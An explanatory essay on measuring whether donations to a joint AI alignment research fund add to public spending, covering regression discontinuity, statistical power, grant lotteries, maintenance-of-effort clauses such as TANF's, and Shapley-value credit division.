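Officials who know somebody will check their spending plan have a reason to understate it, so that later spending looks generous. To guard against this, an auditor could hold a dated copy and compare it with earlier years. Plans also change for reasons unrelated to donors, as probably happened with the Institute's extra £120 million. An evaluator could check whether alignment grants fared worse than the Institute's other programmes, but with only one fund to study, the answer would still depend on judgement.

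The three-year period comes from Gordon's (2003) study of Title I, a federal programme that gives American school districts money according to how many poor children they have. The grants changed sharply when new census figures came out. State and local governments didn't adjust their own funding at first, but within three years local governments had offset a substantial part of the change. An evaluator who stopped after one year would have concluded that the federal money was fully additional.

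### Comparing projects on either side of the line

To learn whether projects depended on their grants, a fund has to compare the teams it paid with similar teams it didn't. Comparing all 60 funded projects with the 41 that were shortlisted but rejected is biased, because reviewers chose the projects they thought were better, and those teams would probably have achieved more even without the money.

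Researchers can reduce this bias by concentrating on projects close to the funding line, as Jacob and Lefgren did with American medical grants. The method is called regression discontinuity, and the Institute of Education Sciences (IES), the research arm of the US education department, describes it in IES's *Statistical Power for Regression Discontinuity Designs in Education Evaluations* (2008). Applied to grants, it has four steps:

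1. Record every project's score before the decision, and the score at which funding stopped.
2. Some years later, measure the same outcome for every team, such as the number of months its members spent on alignment research.
3. Draw a line through the funded projects that relates outcome to score, and another through the rejected ones.
4. Measure the gap between the two lines at the funding cutoff. A jump there is probably the effect of the grant.

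This measures the effect only for projects near the final cutoff, around 60th place. If outside money paid for projects 34 to 60, the result might not hold for those ranked closer to 34th.

The method also needs funding decisions to follow the scores. The Alignment Project's board could depart from them, for example to avoid funding two similar projects. In an example from the World Bank's *Power Calculations for Regression Discontinuity Evaluations*, the evaluator needs nearly three times as many cases when passing the cutoff raises the chance of a grant by 60 percentage points instead of 100.

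The Institute could also use its earlier cutoff, between the 101 shortlisted teams and the roughly 700 it turned away. This would provide many more cases, but shortlisted teams had only a 59% chance of a grant on average, and those that barely made the list probably had a lower chance. Shortlisted teams also got several weeks of expert help with their plans, which may have been useful even to those that got no money.

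### What 101 projects can reveal

Outcomes vary a lot between research teams, so one small group of teams can look better than another by luck. The standard deviation measures this variation. If teams spend an average of 20 months on alignment, with a standard deviation of 12 months, about two-thirds of them will typically spend between 8 and 32 months.

The smallest difference that a comparison can reliably detect depends on how many teams are in each group. For 60 funded and 41 rejected teams, the calculation goes as follows:

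1. The typical error in the measured difference is √(1/60 + 1/41), or about 0.20 standard deviations.
2. To keep false alarms to 5%, researchers count a difference as real only if it is at least 1.96 times that error.
3. A true difference of exactly that size would pass the test only half the time, since luck is as likely to reduce the measured figure as to increase it. To pass 80% of the time, the true difference has to be larger by another 0.84 times the error.
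4. The total is 2.8 times the error, or **0.57 standard deviations**.

In the example, that is nearly seven months. If grants added four months of alignment research per team, the study would probably fail to detect the effect, even though it might be well worth paying for.

A comparison at the funding line is less precise still. Because a project's score determines whether it gets money, it is hard to separate the effect of the grant from that of being a better project. According to the World Bank post, the study needs 1/(1 − ρ²) times as many cases as an experiment that assigns grants at random, where ρ is the correlation between score and funding. With a cutoff in the middle, that is 2.75 times as many if scores are bell-shaped (ρ is about 0.8) and four times as many if they are evenly spread.

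Even these figures hold only if the evaluator uses every project, including those far from the line. Discarding distant projects makes the comparison fairer but leaves less data. Deke and Dragoset (2012), in *Statistical Power for Regression Discontinuity Designs in Education*, reworked four education studies and found that with this approach they would have needed 9 to 17 times as many schools or students as a randomised trial. The table applies these multiples to the Alignment Project as a rough guide.

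| Comparison | Smallest difference it can detect with 101 projects | Projects needed to detect 0.57 |
|---|---|---|
| All funded against all rejected | 0.57 | 101 |
| At the line, bell-shaped scores | 0.94 | about 280 |
| At the line, evenly spread scores | 1.14 | about 400 |
| At the line, distant projects discarded | 1.7 to 2.3 | about 900 to 1,700 |

IES found that such studies in schools become precise enough only if researchers also measure the outcome before the programme begins. A fund could do the same by asking applicants how much alignment research they had done in the previous three years. If past work explained half the variation in later work, the simple comparison could detect an effect as small as 0.40 standard deviations, instead of 0.57.

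The choice of outcome matters even more. Whether a team did the proposed research at all is a yes-or-no outcome, so its standard deviation is at most 50 percentage points, and the simple comparison can detect a gap of about 28 points. The actual gap could easily be larger, since most funded teams will do the work and many rejected newcomers won't. A fund of this size can probably find out whether its grants make projects happen, but it is very unlikely to be able to show that they lead to more important discoveries.

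### Drawing lots

A lottery avoids comparing better projects with worse ones. Reviewers fund the clearly excellent proposals, reject the clearly weak ones and draw lots among those they can't confidently rank. The winners and losers of the draw then differ only by chance.

Funders already award some grants by lot for other reasons. In 2022 the British Academy, which supports research in the humanities and social sciences, began a trial that awards its Small Research Grants by lot among applications that meet its quality threshold. It wanted to save assessors' time and reduce unconscious bias. It extended the trial to another scheme in 2024.

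A joint alignment fund could use a lottery only for grants paid for with outside money. Suppose public money pays for the top 33 projects on a shortlist of 101. Outside money pays for the next seven and for 20 drawn by lottery from the 40 after that, and the fund rejects the last 21. The fund still makes 60 grants, and it can compare lottery winners and losers among the kind of project that outside money pays for. With 20 winners and 20 losers, the smallest difference it could detect would be 0.89 standard deviations. After three rounds, this would fall to 0.51.

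*Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?* (Stafford, Rombach and colleagues, 2023) describes a more ambitious trial, which would test whether choosing medical projects by lot produces better results than letting a panel choose. To have a 90% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations, the trial would need 264 funded projects. If one application in five succeeded, that would mean 1,320 applications, and a large British health funder with four panels would take about seven years to collect them. Results for patients would arrive after 17 years at the earliest.

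An alignment fund would be testing the effect of a grant rather than comparing two ways of choosing grants, so it doesn't need to run that experiment. It could also measure an outcome that comes sooner than a new treatment reaching patients. Stafford and colleagues guessed that even their trial might cost only about £1 million, not counting the grants, which the funder would have awarded anyway.

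Persuading funders is the harder obstacle. A company that has given £5.6 million may not want chance to decide which projects it pays for, and a grantmaker may believe that it can tell which is better of the proposals ranked 45th and 65th. A lottery would waste some of the money if the grantmaker is right, but very little if it is wrong.

### Following the teams that got nothing

All of these comparisons require the fund to find out what happened to rejected applicants. The application form could ask applicants for permission to contact them later and for a short account of what they would do without a grant. Reviewers shouldn't see that account, because applicants who knew it affected their chances would claim to need the money.

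The fund could then write to every team after one, two and three years. It should ask whether the project went ahead, how much of it was done, who paid for it, and what the researchers worked on instead. The last two answers matter because a rejected project may have gone ahead only because a foundation took money away from another project. Stafford and colleagues say that researchers must decide before they start how to treat certain events, including a team winning money from another source. A test of whether a grant was necessary has to include teams that won money elsewhere, because they are evidence that a project could go ahead without the grant.

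Some rejected applicants won't reply. Suppose 31 of 41 do, and 12 of those say they did the work anyway. That is 39% of those who replied, but the figure for all 41 could be from 29%, if none of the teams that didn't reply did the work, to 54%, if all of them did. Publications and other funders' grant lists could narrow this range. They would also help check what the funded teams say, since those teams have a reason to claim they couldn't have done the work without the money.

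### Promises to maintain public spending

Records can show that public money fell, but only after the donor has paid. A donor can try to prevent the drop with a maintenance-of-effort clause, in which the recipient promises to keep its own spending above a certain level.

Temporary Assistance for Needy Families, the main American cash welfare programme for families with children, shows how such a clause works and how recipients get round it. The federal government gives states $16.5 billion a year. In return, each state must spend at least 80% of what it spent on the programme's predecessors in 1994, or 75% if it meets certain standards. A state that falls short loses a dollar of federal money for each dollar of the shortfall, according to *Temporary Assistance for Needy Families* (2012), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

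States have met part of this requirement by counting spending by organisations outside government. GAO's *Temporary Assistance for Needy Families* (2024) reports that Ohio covered 8.8% of its requirement in 2023 with spending by an association of food banks. New Mexico covered 15% with spending by non-governmental organisations, which it asked to report their volunteers' hours as well as money. New Mexico could therefore have met an 80% requirement with public spending at only 68% of its 1994 level. In 2015, 16 states counted contributions from outside government, according to GAO.

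The equivalent in an alignment fund would be a ministry that promised £15 million and counted OpenAI's £5.6 million towards it. The US health department proposed to stop states from counting donations (Federal Register, 2023), but the rule was still not final when GAO reported in December 2024.

A government can also get round the clause by relabelling what it already spends. Officials in Illinois and Massachusetts look for existing programmes that fit the law's broad purposes and count the spending on those. A science ministry could do the same by classing some of its existing work on software security as alignment research. A floor based on past spending also doesn't protect increases that the government would otherwise have made. If it would have raised its alignment budget from £15 million to £20 million, it could forgo the £5 million increase and still keep a promise to spend at least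 £15 million.

The Global Fund pays for programmes against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria in poorer countries. Governments must commit to increase their spending on both these programmes and health as a whole, according to Friends of the Global Fight's *Global Fund Accountability Mechanisms*. Requiring both makes it harder for a ministry to increase spending on the programmes by cutting other health spending. The Global Fund withholds at least 15% of a country's allocation to make sure the government keeps its commitments.

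However, a 15% penalty is a weak deterrent to a large cut. On a £12 million gift, the penalty is £1.8 million. If a ministry withdraws £1 million of its own money, the programme loses £2.8 million in total, which might deter the ministry. If it withdraws £10 million, the programme loses £11.8 million, only 18% more than the cut itself. The American penalty doubles the programme's loss from a cut of any size, until the grant runs out.

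Enforcement depends on knowing what governments spend. Aidspan, which reports on the Global Fund, lists late and unreliable data on health spending among the problems with the Fund's policy, along with disagreement over how and when countries should report. In a report with figures to the end of 2025, the Fund's inspector general still called for better monitoring and enforcement. A British department has better accounts than many health ministries, but those accounts may not list alignment spending separately.

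Donations may add more when the recipient can't easily divert money to other uses. Cascio, Gordon and Reber (2013) found in *Local Responses to Federal Grants* that the introduction of Title I raised school spending in the average southern district by 50 cents for each federal dollar. Spending rose more in districts that had less scope to cut local taxes in response.

### Paying only for new public money

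A donor can also pay only if public spending rises. Suppose a ministry spends £15 million a year on alignment, and a donor offers £1 for every £1 above that. If the ministry spends £20 million, the donor pays £5 million. An ordinary match would also match the £15 million the ministry was going to spend anyway.

The Wellcome Trust's deal in 1998 had a similar condition. But if the ministry won't spend more, researchers get none of the donor's money. A ministry that expects the offer can also delay some of this year's grants so that they count as new money next year, which is a reason to base the offer on average spending over several years.

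For an alignment fund, a reasonable agreement would count only taxpayers' money towards the spending floor, list the existing programmes that don't qualify, raise the floor with inflation and release the gift in yearly instalments after the department has reported its spending. The law on donations to the National Science Foundation may prevent it from accepting a gift with such conditions, but it could announce its own share in the call for proposals. A donor giving £5.6 million may also lack the bargaining power to get a government to agree to all of these terms.

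A joint fund should at least be able to get each funder's share published. This would cost the government almost nothing, and ministers have already done it for the AI Biosecurity Lab. Anyone could then see whether the public contribution fell in the next round.

### Dividing the credit

Even with perfect records, partners can disagree about who deserves credit. Suppose a government alone would fund 33 projects, donors alone would fund 15, and together they fund 60. These numbers are invented, though 33 and 60 are close to the earlier estimates for the Alignment Project.

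Without the donors, there would have been 33 projects instead of 60, so 27 depended on them. Without the government, there would have been 15, so 45 depended on it. Both counts are correct, but they add up to 72 because 12 projects needed both partners and were counted twice.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory, divides the 60 without counting anything twice. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, recommends it to charitable donors. It imagines the partners joining in every possible order, credits each with what it adds on arrival, and takes the average:

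- If the government joins first, it adds 33 projects and the donors add 27.
- If the donors join first, they add 15 and the government adds 45.
- The government's average is (33 + 45)/2 = 39, and the donors' is (15 + 27)/2 = 21.

| | Government | Donors | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects funded alone | 33 | 15 | 48 |
| Projects lost if it stayed away | 45 | 27 | 72 |
| Shapley value | 39 | 21 | 60 |

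Each partner gets the projects that it would have funded alone plus half of the 12 that needed both.

A donor deciding whether to give to the fund or to an unrelated cause, such as an opera house, should use 27, because that is how many projects would disappear without its money. A donor deciding whether to join the fund or run its own programme should use 12, because a joint fund produces 60 projects and separate programmes would produce 33 + 15 = 48, assuming they didn't pick the same ones. The government should use 45 when it considers withdrawing and leaving the fund to the donors. The figures of 39 and 21 are for annual reports, where several funders want to claim a share of the same achievement.

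Sempere goes further and argues that donors should use Shapley values to choose what to fund. In one of his examples, two people with $1,000 each can pay jointly for a project that does 15 units of good, or separately for two projects that do 10 units each. Each can truthfully say that the joint project's 15 units depended on them, so both may prefer it, although the separate projects would do 20 units in total. If they used Shapley values, each would get credit for 7.5 units from the joint project or 10 from a separate one, and so would choose the separate projects. But they could also make that choice by talking to each other and comparing the totals, which partners in a joint fund are well placed to do.

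Shapley values can also overstate what a gift added. Suppose the government would have funded 55 projects without the donors, with the other numbers unchanged. The gift then added only five projects, but the donors' Shapley value is (15 + 5)/2 = 10. A donor who used that figure to decide whether to give again would expect twice as much as the gift achieved.

The answer also depends on how the partners are counted. If the government's side consists of two public bodies, and it can fund nothing unless both take part, the donors' Shapley value in the original example falls from 21 to 19, even though no one's spending has changed. The Alignment Project has three British public bodies and more than a dozen other backers, so its partners would have to agree on which of them to count separately before anyone calculated the shares.
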